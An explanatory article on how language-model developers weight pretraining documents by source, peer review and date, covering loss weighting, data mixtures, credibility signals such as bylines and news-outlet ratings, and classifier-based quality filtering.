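# Weighting pretraining documents by source, expert review and date

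## How documents come to count more or less in training

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining, and much of what it can later state about the world comes from that collection. The documents include refereed articles, news reports, product manuals and anonymous forum posts. Weighting by source makes some documents count more than others because of who wrote them, who checked them or when they appeared. A developer may want this year's page on tax law to shape the model more than a page from 2016, or a refereed article on a vaccine more than an anonymous post about it. Standard training has no such preference built in, but a developer can add one at several points.

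### The training loss and its weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token that could come next. If a document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model might give Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.5 at the last word. The penalty at that position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which here is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make Canberra a little more probable. If the model had given Canberra a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11 and the adjustment much smaller. A forum post with "Sydney" in the same place would make Sydney more probable instead, because the loss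 measures how well the model predicted the document, regardless of whether the document is right.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a document's loss is simply the sum of the losses at its tokens. For a collection of N documents the general training objective is then

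$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the parameters, ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the loss on document i, and λ<sub>i</sub> for the weight of that document. In ordinary training every λ<sub>i</sub> has the same value.

Equal values of λ do not give sources equal influence. If T<sub>k</sub> is the number of tokens from source k, T the total, and ℓ̄<sub>k</sub> the average loss per token in that source, the ordinary objective, averaged over all tokens, becomes

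$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k}\frac{T_k}{T}\,\bar{\ell}_k(\theta)$$

Even when nobody assigns weights to a corpus, each source is weighted by its share of the tokens. A ten-thousand-word rant counts ten times as much as a thousand-word correction of it, and a page that fifty sites have copied counts fifty times unless someone removes the copies.

Leaving a corpus unweighted is also a decision about sources, because each source then counts in proportion to its size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the data for OpenAI's GPT-3 came to roughly 499 billion tokens, of which a filtered web crawl held 410 billion and English Wikipedia 3 billion. Unweighted, the crawl would have had an 82% share and Wikipedia 0.6%. The developers set the shares at 60% and 3% instead.

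### Dropping, sampling, scaling and labelling

A developer can use a fact about a document, such as that it was refereed or published in 2016, to decide whether to drop it, sample it more or less often, scale its loss, or label it.

A hypothetical corpus illustrates dropping, sampling and scaling. It contains 10 million tokens of journal articles, 30 million of news and 60 million of forum posts, and the training run is 100 million tokens long. The developer wants to give journals 30% of the weight, news 30% and forums 40%.

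| | Journal articles | News | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens supplied | 10 million | 30 million | 60 million |
| Weight if left alone | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Dropping: tokens kept, each read three times | 10 million | 10 million | 13.3 million |
| Sampling: number of passes over the source | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Loss scaling: multiplier, everything read once | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Weight after any one of these | 30% | 30% | 40% |

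Dropping documents reaches the target by discarding two thirds of the corpus, including 20 million tokens of news that the developer had no objection to. With sampling, the model trains on all the news once, on the journals three times (repetition has its own limits), and on only two thirds of the forum text. With loss scaling, the model trains on everything once, and the loss on each journal token is multiplied by three.

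These are all choices of λ in the formula. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for steering data during training, explains that dropping restricts λ to 0 or 1, sampling by source gives all documents from a source the same λ, and loss scaling lets λ take any value from zero up. Liang and colleagues also point out that a dropped document requires no computation, whereas a document with a small multiplier must still pass through the model before the multiplier can apply.

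Scaling is also noisier than sampling. Models learn from batches of texts. In a batch of one hundred equally long texts, sampling would include thirty journal articles at normal weight, while scaling would include ten at triple weight. On average, both batches push the model equally hard towards what journals contain, but ten articles are a rougher sample of journals than thirty, and scaling also triples the effect of each article's oddities. However, sampling has to reuse the same 10 million tokens repeatedly.

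Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested whether changing a source's loss weight has a different effect from changing its share of the mixture. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Keeping that mixture fixed, they doubled the relative loss weight of the mathematics. Scores rose from 27.67 to 38.59 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 31.40 to 32.27 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Larger multipliers improved mathematics further but eventually reduced performance on general knowledge. They also proved, for a simplified model with two unrelated sources, that no change of mixture can match or beat separately tuned loss weights on both sources. The reported scores generally come from single runs, so the gain of less than a point on MMLU deserves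 little trust, but the gain in mathematics is too large to dismiss. On this evidence, how much of a source the model reads and how strongly it learns from that source are separate controls. But the sources differed in subject rather than standing, so the experiment doesn't show whether peer-reviewed documents should get double weight or no extra weight.

The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) warns that poorly set data weights may destabilise training or overemphasise a narrow signal.

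A developer can also label a document without changing its weight, for instance by putting a line with "peer-reviewed, 2021" ahead of an article. The model then learns to predict the article given that line. In principle it can learn that "The capital of Australia is" tends to be followed by "Sydney" in unedited posts and by "Canberra" in reference works, whereas a model trained without labels has to learn some average of the two. Labels can have this effect even if their own tokens have a loss weight of zero. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) explains that each token is used in training both as a target to predict and as context for later tokens, and that its loss describes only its role as a target. The effects of a label are harder to measure than those of a multiplier. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study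 with artificial grammars, found that labels left the average loss almost unchanged but altered other measures of what the model had learned.

Developers already scale losses, though seldom according to who wrote the text. The method in *Rho-1* (2024) scores every token with a reference model and trains only on the high-scoring ones. Further pretraining with this method on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across nine mathematics tasks. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) bases its weights on word frequencies, while the earlier methods it reviews use the model's uncertainty, a reference model or performance on a validation set. All of these methods derive the weight from the text itself or from how a model responds to it, without considering who wrote it.

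### Four things called quality

Developers usually justify extra weight by the higher "quality" of the favoured text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, complain that the field often leaves the word undefined and offers Wikipedia as an example in place of a definition. It covers at least four properties. A document may have a known origin, so that a reader can establish who wrote and published it. It may have gone through review by someone other than its author. It may be true. And it may be useful for a benchmark, meaning that training on it raises the score on some standard test. Four invented documents each have one of these and lack the rest:

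- A man signs and dates a post on his own website that blames a phone mast for the low water in the local reservoir. Anyone can trace the post to him. Nobody checked it, it is false, and no test asks about the reservoir.
- Two referees passed a paper on a chemical reaction that no other laboratory could reproduce. A scraper copied the body of the text and lost the title, the authors and the journal. Review is all it has.
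- An anonymous forum user writes that the footbridge in a certain village was shut on Tuesday, and it was.
- An unsigned file of multiple-choice questions comes with an answer key full of mistakes. Training on it could still raise a test score, because the model picks up the layout of such questions.

Most documents are less clear-cut than this, and the properties tend to go together. Review would be pointless if reviewed text were no more often true than other text. It is less clear how closely the properties go together. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that even academic papers vary a great deal in quality as measured by peer review.

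The instructions to an automated data analyst in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) define good pretraining text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) sorts eleven measures of quality into language, knowledge, difficulty and correctness of information. Both include accuracy, but neither has a main category for a document's origin or review, so a system that follows them must judge accuracy from the document's text alone.

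Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which scores web pages by their similarity to chosen texts. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference in the scores. The filter therefore could not tell reliable publishers from unreliable ones. The experiment is only a rough test of whether the filter could tell true articles from false ones, because the ratings apply to whole outlets and unreliable outlets also print true stories.

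### From Reddit votes to Wikipedia's references

Early developers of large models used human judgement about sources, mostly indirectly. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted web pages that people had filtered, but found it too expensive to do the filtering themselves. They instead took pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three "karma", the site's tally of votes. They treated the votes as a sign that users had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny". This yielded slightly over 8 million documents. They removed Wikipedia because other datasets also contain it, which could have complicated their tests. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes an extended version that added links from January to October 2018, for a total of 20.3 million documents.

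Reddit users' votes brought a good deal of edited text into the GPT-2 dataset, even though users may vote for a page just because it is funny. In an open reconstruction of the dataset, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post at the top.

For the next models, developers selected web pages that resembled chosen texts. Longpre and colleagues list these texts: Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages for GPT-3; Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for Google's PaLM and GLaM; and, for Meta's LLaMA, the pages that Wikipedia cites as references. LLaMA's choice comes closest to using review, since a Wikipedia editor had thought each page worth citing. But Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a classifier on those pages and kept the pages it classified as references,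 so an uncited page could be included if it resembled the cited ones.

Developers also did not treat review consistently when they set the shares of whole sources. GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and 0.44 over the web crawl, and its developers said they sampled sources more often if they viewed them as higher-quality. Touvron and colleagues went over Wikipedia 2.45 times and books 2.23 times, but over scientific preprints only 1.06 times, about the same as ordinary web pages. *GLaM* (2021) evidently gave news no extra weight for having been edited. News supplied 650 billion tokens and got 2% of the mixture, while Wikipedia supplied 3 billion and got 6%, so Wikipedia counted 650 times as much per token. Social media conversations, with 174 billion tokens and 28% of the mixture, counted about fifty times as much per token as news.

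GLaM's developers set each source's share of the training data by how the source performed in a smaller model, while guarding against over-sampling small sources. DeepMind also used benchmark performance to choose the mix for its Gopher model. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the team fixed Wikipedia at 2% and code at 3%, tried several ways of dividing the rest among web pages, books and news, and kept the one that did well across its tests.

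Developers still set each source's share of the training data by hand or by experiment. For the last phase of one training run, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists two passes over a database of open-access books and a tenth of a pass over a much larger collection of research papers, which still made up 12% of the tokens. *NeoMME* (2026) gives sampling weights for 58 datasets and cautions that these configured values can differ from the actual shares of tokens used in training.

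None of these recipes weights an individual document by its author, by a record of who checked it, or by its date. A classifier uses only the text. Adding a record of the document's source, review and date could help where the text is not enough to judge reliability. For example, a fabricated experiment can read exactly like a real one, and a withdrawn table of drug doses can look the same as the current one. The value of the record depends on how common such cases are. If the text already shows nearly everything relevant, extra weight for a named author or a famous journal adds little beyond a preference for names.

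## Recording who wrote a document and who checked it

A web crawler saves a page's text, its address and the time of the visit. To weight the page by its author or reviewers, a developer has to identify them from the page's code, its wording or an outside list. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) calls any such clue a credibility signal. It separates clues in the text, such as emotional appeals, from clues about its context, such as the site's reputation. Authorship and review are part of the context, which a crawl captures only partly.

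### Addresses, bylines and institutions

The domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as bbc.co.uk. It is the only signal that every crawled page has. It shows who controls the site, but that helps little in judging reliability unless somebody has already assessed the site. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) excluded sites with very few links and still counted 45 to 51 million domains in each of three monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The expert ratings they used cover 11,520 domains, or about 0.02% of the domains counted. The rated domains probably hold a much larger share of the text, since they include large newspapers.

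A language model can't fill the gap by reading the domain name. Kondrup and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the domain name and asked for a credibility score between 0 and 1. Its average error was 0.162, hardly better than the 0.167 from giving every site the average score, and it returned no score for about a fifth of the sites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 identified migrationcenter.co.uk as a specialist site on UK immigration, although fact-checkers give it a low rating. A domain's age is no better guide. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) lists 2,672 domains, nearly all with known credibility problems, and their median age is 14 years. A forger can also register a name one letter away from a newspaper's, or buy a lapsed domain that still has its old reputation.

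A byline names the person responsible for the text. *SourceBench* (2026) grades bylines on a scale from 5, for a named author with credentials that a reader can check, to 1, for a fake persona or an AI-generated face. Many sites also put the author's name in structured data, which are labelled fields in the page's code that search engines read. Brinkmann (2024) reported structured data of some kind on 50.6% of 3.35 billion pages in a Common Crawl release. The share of pages with a labelled author must be lower, by an unknown amount. The trade site PPC Land lists "author" among the fields that appear on more than 10 million domains. Publishers fill in these fields themselves, partly to attract search traffic. *It's All About The Cards* (2021) cites an observation from 2013 that sites adopted the main labelling scheme because they feared ranking lower without it.

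When a page's code has no author field, software must find the name on the page. In *Author Unknown*, Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues (2024) tested five packages and their own model on 754 news articles in ten languages. Trafilatura and Go-Readability were the most consistent, but every package's results varied greatly between languages. Some sites print the name inside an image or credit a news agency. Others name nobody. Annotators marked only 41 authors in 100 Hindi articles, so at least 59 of those articles had none. A developer who favoured pages with a detectable byline would therefore partly favour some languages over others.

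Scholarly papers usually state the author's institution, but few other pages do. Of all the signals, affiliation comes closest to measuring only the author's status. It shows who employs the author, but universities do not normally review their staff's papers before the staff post them. The affiliation may also be wrong, because two researchers can share a name and anyone can type an affiliation into a manuscript.

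### How consistent peer review is

Peer-review status records that an editor or committee accepted a paper after specialists had read it. Only scholarly work can have this status, and a copy on the author's own site often omits the journal's name. A publisher can fake the status by charging authors a fee and skipping the review.

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees to measure how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the 2014 experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compare it with the 2021 repeat.

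| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers. A paper that one committee accepted had roughly an even chance of being accepted by the other, while a paper that one rejected had about a one in seven chance. Acceptance is therefore informative but noisy. Selection for a talk or "spotlight" is much less informative. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for these and agreed on three, where chance alone would have produced about one. A developer has some reason to record that a conference accepted a paper, but very little reason to record that it gave the paper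 a spotlight.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. The scores did not correlate significantly with citations seven years later among 414 accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, which would favour using review as a minimum standard rather than to rank papers.

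These experiments measure agreement, not correctness. Two committees that judged papers only by counting their references would agree perfectly. Conferences also select for novelty and interest, so many of the disagreements may have had nothing to do with errors. Some did involve errors. In 2021 the organisers rejected four papers, each accepted by one committee, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Results from one machine-learning conference also don't establish how consistent a medical journal is.

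### Wikipedia grades and revision histories

English Wikipedia awards its two top grades, Featured Article and Good Article, after a review that excludes the article's own editors. *A Test of Time* (Israeli, Jurgens and Romero, 2024) reports that 0.1% of all articles are Featured and 0.49% are Good. Of the articles that had ever been Featured, 16% later lost the grade, as did 6% of those that had ever been Good.

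Other grades are less dependable. Individual editors typically assign the lower ones, according to *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024), and most language editions have their own grading scheme. Groups of editors that cover particular subjects can give the same article different grades. Anyone can also add or delete the marker for a top grade, so Israeli and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted for five revisions or thirty days.

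Every article has a revision history, which shows when each account changed the text. A long history may reflect careful checking or a dispute, and one person can run several accounts. Since the reviewers judged a particular revision, a provenance record needs both the revision number and the grade.

### Ratings of news outlets

NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, awards up to 100 points on nine criteria. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 for correcting errors. A site earns either all of a criterion's points or none, and needs 60 to pass (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022, *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*). A site that repeatedly publishes false content could therefore pass with 78 points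 if it met every other criterion. A site can also gain points by disclosing its owners, without improving its articles.

NewsGuard reports in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources, including podcasts and television networks. Even if all of these were websites, they would make up less than 0.1% of the domains in Kondrup and colleagues' snapshots. Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined an edition of NewsGuard's ratings with about 12,000 domains in *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* and found that about 76% of the sources were American.

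Rating services mostly agree on which outlets are better than others. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. Even so, it isn't safe to apply the same cut-off to every service's ratings. With a cut-off of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the outlets rated by one group of fact-checkers would fail, against 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers had rated mostly poor sites. Services can also disagree about a single outlet, such as Common Dreams, which scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

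Pratelli and Petrocchi compared NewsGuard's verdicts on 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index and found agreement on 77.4%, though the two would have agreed on about 61% if each had passed the same number of outlets at random. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard passed the outlet and the Index failed it. They differed mainly over outlets' policies, such as stating who owns and funds them, and agreed more about the articles themselves. Luehring and colleagues advise using the continuous scores, because pass-or-fail labels can distort trends over time.

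Raters who agree may share a bias. Critics have accused NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets, but Complexity Science Hub (2025) reported finding no evidence of this.

### Links and citations

A site that links to another may be recommending it or attacking it. Each of Kondrup and colleagues' snapshots contains at least a billion links between domains. In the December 2024 snapshot, a model that used only links predicted the experts' ratings with an average error of 0.128, compared with 0.118 for a model that used only the sites' text. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.111, so the text already contained most of the information that these models could recover. The link model's largest error on a single site was 0.763, compared with 0.506 for the text model. Owners of several sites can also inflate link-based scores by linking their sites to each other.

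Citations between papers have similar weaknesses. They measure attention, and a paper can attract attention for its errors as well as its discoveries. Older papers have had more time to be cited, and authors can cite themselves or trade citations with colleagues.

### One newspaper, many kinds of page

A domain-level signal gives every page on a site the same value. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the *New York Times* high for factual reporting but makes an exception for some opinion pieces, as *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) notes. The service bases its ratings on at least ten headlines and five stories. If a developer weights documents by this rating, a guest column gets the same weight as a report on a court case.

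Under a domain-level weight, an article that an advertiser paid for also gets the newspaper's score. NewsGuard's criteria include clear labelling of advertising, so a newspaper can raise its score by labelling its sponsored articles, which then get the higher score too. Software that strips menus and banners from a page may also remove the words "paid post", leaving nothing in the training text to distinguish the advertisement from the news. A domain-level weight can also be too low for reliable articles, because low-rated sites often reprint stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, as Lin and colleagues point out. On hosts such as WordPress and Medium, which Lin and colleagues left out of their analysis, the domain identifies only the company that stores the page.

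A document-level signal describes the page itself, such as its byline, a publisher's tag for opinion or advertising, or a fact-checker's verdict on that article. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines page-level verdicts with ratings of whole domains, but fact-checkers can examine only a tiny part of the web. A sensible record stores page-level and domain-level signals in separate fields, with the page's details overriding the site's reputation.

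Publishers can often supply these details. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a corpus built from 21.7 million Swedish articles from Bonnier News publications and filtered partly by the archive's tags and article types. The group's newspapers and magazines frequently share articles. When a developer removes the duplicates, the remaining record should list every publication that ran the piece. Otherwise, only the publication whose copy was kept will get credit.

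### What existing corpora record

Other corpora keep records for legal reasons. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) sorts 211.1 billion tokens into three tiers by the risk of a copyright claim. The first tier holds text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, the second holds computer code from curated repositories, and the third holds government works and similar material. The first tier includes encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, but also text generated by openly licensed models, so a developer who mistook it for the best-reviewed tier would give extra weight to machine-written exercises. The corpus also names its component datasets, which include medical papers, patents and company filings, so a developer could look up what checking each kind of document receives.

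Many developers publish far less. In 2023 Longpre and colleagues described a "documentation debt". The developers of many prominent models had not explained how they chose their data, and others had listed their procedures but seldom gave reasons for them. Of the 17 well-known models or model families that Longpre and colleagues tabulated, only two had fully public training data. Eight more had public component datasets, but their final mixture was not public. The table covers broad types of source, filters and the year of collection, but has no column for authorship or review.

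### Three records and their gaps

Suppose two researchers post a preprint about night shifts and blood pressure, a journal later publishes a revised version, and a blogger summarises it. A developer who found all three in a crawl might record the following.

| | Preprint | Published version | Blog summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Preprint server | Journal's site | Blog host |
| Author | Two names, from the paper | Same two names, from the journal | Unknown |
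| Institution | A university, by the authors' own statement | Same | Unknown |
| Review before posting | Not by this journal, which received it later; elsewhere unknown | Yes, according to the journal | Unknown |
| Outlet rating | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Links and citations | Unknown | Cites 40 papers; citations received unknown | Links to the published version |
| Relation to the others | Earlier version | Revised version of the preprint | Summary by another writer |

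The journal's review applies to the revised text. The referees never saw the blog post, and they may have made the authors withdraw a claim that is still in the preprint. Software can also easily misattribute the blog post. *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013) found that the site researchblogging.org embedded bibliographic data describing the paper under discussion. A program that trusted this data would record the blogger's summary as a refereed article by the two researchers.

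Filling the unknown cells with "no" would mislabel some reviewed papers as unreviewed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 papers went through review, but a program finds the evidence for only 200. The other 800 have a blank, although 200 of them were reviewed. If the developer codes the blanks as "unreviewed" and gives reviewed papers triple weight, those 200 papers lose the extra weight. The mistake would also distort any later study of whether review matters. If 90% of the reviewed papers and 60% of the others were accurate, the group labelled "unreviewed" would appear 67.5% accurate, and the measured difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to 22.5.

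Treating a missing record as a good sign is no safer. Loth and colleagues warn that a domain missing from their list of problem sites is unknown rather than reliable. Lin and colleagues had to convert a similar blacklist into scores, and they gave every site not on it the top score of 1. That included whatdoesitmean.com, which the other raters who had assessed it scored between 0 and 0.11.

A blank author field can still be informative if a person has checked the page for a name. *SourceBench* gives a page only 2 points out of 5 if it lists no author where a reader would expect one. To apply that rule, a program must distinguish a page without a byline from one whose byline it failed to read, so the record needs separate values for "none stated" and "not found".

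The developer can give papers with unknown status a weight between the other two. If p is the share of them that went through review, which a hand-checked sample can estimate, then

$$\lambda_{\text{unknown}}=p\,\lambda_{\text{reviewed}}+(1-p)\,\lambda_{\text{unreviewed}}$$

If p is a quarter and reviewed and unreviewed papers have weights of 3 and 1, each of the 800 papers gets 1.5, and their total weight is the same as it would be if the developer knew every paper's status. The reviewed papers among them still get too little weight and the rest too much. The developer also has to estimate p separately for each language and type of site, because gaps are more common in some than in others, and a single figure would penalise reviewed work from places that keep poor records.

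## Scoring web pages by their likeness to chosen texts

Most web pages have no record of review, so developers usually judge a page by its text alone. They choose documents they consider good, called the reference set, and train a small model, called a quality classifier, to score web pages by their similarity to that set. They keep the highest-scoring pages and drop the rest, so each page has a weight λ of 1 or 0.

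### From a reference set to a filtered crawl

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford. It has four steps:

1. Embed the documents. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar documents get similar lists. The study used lists of 384 numbers.
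2. Train the classifier. The developer takes equally many documents from the reference set and the crawl, and fits a formula that estimates from an embedding how probable it is that the document came from the reference set.
3. Score the crawl. Each page's score is that probability, between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the top fraction. The developer scores a sample of the crawl to find the cut-off that, say, 10% of pages exceed, and keeps every page above it.

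The bad examples come from the crawl as a whole, without anyone judging individual pages, so they can include excellent ones. The classifier can use any difference between the reference texts and the crawl to tell them apart. One of the study's reference sets, OpenOrca, consists of instructions with answers, and its texts are shorter than those in the crawl, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing the mix of lengths in OpenOrca did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when the researchers chose crawl pages of similar length as the bad examples.

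### Why the score follows a ratio

Let p<sub>R</sub>(x) be the probability of drawing page x from the reference set and p<sub>W</sub>(x) the probability of drawing it from the web crawl. Half of the classifier's examples come from each, so by Bayes' rule the probability that x came from the reference set is

$$s(x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,p_R(x)}{\tfrac12\,p_R(x)+\tfrac12\,p_W(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_R(x)}{p_W(x)}$$

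A perfect classifier would give exactly this score, and a real one approximates it. Since r/(1+r) rises with r, ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio r. The example below compares two pages, which are easier to think of as two kinds of page because their probabilities are far too high for single pages.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the reference set | 0.02 | 0.004 |
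| Probability in the web crawl | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 0.67 | 0.80 |

B gets the higher score, although A is five times as likely in the reference set. If the reference set is an encyclopedia, A might be short biographies of footballers and B articles on crystals. The encyclopedia has five times as many of these biographies as articles on crystals, but the web has ten times as many pages about footballers as about crystals. With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter would keep the pages about crystals and drop those about footballers.

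Another method, importance sampling, selects pages so that their mix matches that of the reference set. If the reference set has five pages of kind A for every page of kind B, the selection will have about the same ratio. Importance sampling is a better way to get more text like the reference set than a quality classifier, though developers often describe classifiers that way.

### Filtered text can move away from the reference set

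Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results, always keeping enough text to avoid repetition. Their reference sets were:

- OpenOrca, with 3 million documents;
- KnowledgePile, with 1 million documents gathered from public text for their knowledge;
- openwebmath, with 6.3 million mathematical pages;
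- a mixture of forum explanations and instructions;
- ARC-Easy, a test of about 2,250 school science questions.

Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, except with openwebmath, where the strictest filter lowered it, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. The researchers also measured each model's loss on its own reference set. If the filter collected text like the reference set, this loss should have fallen as the filter tightened. It did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other sets, it fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

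A standard identity helps to interpret the U. If a model has learned the distribution F of its filtered training text perfectly, its expected loss on the reference set R is

$$H(R)+\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,F)$$

where H(R), the entropy of the reference set, does not depend on the filter, and the second term measures how far F is from R. A rising loss therefore means that the filtered text is moving away from the reference set.

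Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile, the reference set, into ten groups by the classifier's score to see which parts the models predicted less well. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group, while the average across all ten followed the U-shaped curve. The bottom groups contain the documents most similar to ordinary web pages, as in the footballers example. The top groups were closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding space, which explains how accuracy on that test could improve while the match to KnowledgePile got worse.

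When OpenOrca was the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy. When ARC-Easy was the reference set, its models did better on both measures.

The researchers also tested whether filtered text can beat the reference set used to filter it. Reference sets are normally too small to train on, so they used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl as a new, larger one. They then trained a second classifier on it and kept the top 1% of pages. A model trained on the new reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and a model trained equally long on the 1% reached 53.8%. Since the new reference set was also filtered web text, the result may mostly confirm that a stricter filter raises test scores. It doesn't show that filtered web pages would beat an equally large library of refereed articles.

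### Whether the score measures quality at all

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test for any measure of quality. Dataset A counts as better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B does. With unlimited training, the model trained on B would predict B better, but with limited training, a model may learn grammar so much faster from clean text that it ends up better even at predicting garbled text.

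They first checked the test on datasets whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of documents. Datasets with fewer shuffled documents were better, and training on them mostly improved predictions on the worse ones. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can run the test on a small model before a large training run.

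With OpenOrca as the classifier's reference set, training on higher-scoring pages gave no consistent advantage. When the researchers divided the crawl into non-overlapping slices, those from the middle of the ranking did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because the middle slices were more varied.

The test is demanding, because a refereed chemistry paper may be accurate and well written and still be poor preparation for predicting hotel advertisements. Failing the test shows that the scores do not form a single scale from bad text to good, but it is not evidence about how true the high-scoring pages are. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using classifiers to remove bad text in bulk, and advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

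A filter can remove noisy text without a reference set. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 9.20 across 20 tests when its training data was filtered by word frequencies alone, compared with 7.09 using a quality classifier and 5.78 with no such filtering. These are low scores from small training runs, but they fit the view that much of the benefit comes from discarding noise.

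### Forum explanations against Wikipedia

The choice of reference set still makes a large difference to test scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing training data, in which teams filter the same crawl and train the same models. Its developers trained a classifier on each of four reference sets, kept the 10% of pages each classifier scored highest, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The core score below is an average over a range of standard tests.

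| Reference set | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and forum explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The winning set combined instructions from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset for training assistants, with explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users answer questions in simple terms and vote on the answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that question-and-answer text therefore dominates the set, rather than encyclopedic or book prose. Neither part had editorial review, and the human judgement in the set came from Reddit votes, as with GPT-2.

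Since most of the tests consist of questions, a classifier that rewards question-and-answer text has an advantage. The 5.3-point lead over Wikipedia on the core score is substantial, though the developers say they could not sufficiently study variation between runs. The MMLU scores are less informative, because guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions. Nait Saada and colleagues later found that the same mixture was a good choice across tests, but no reference set was best on all of them.

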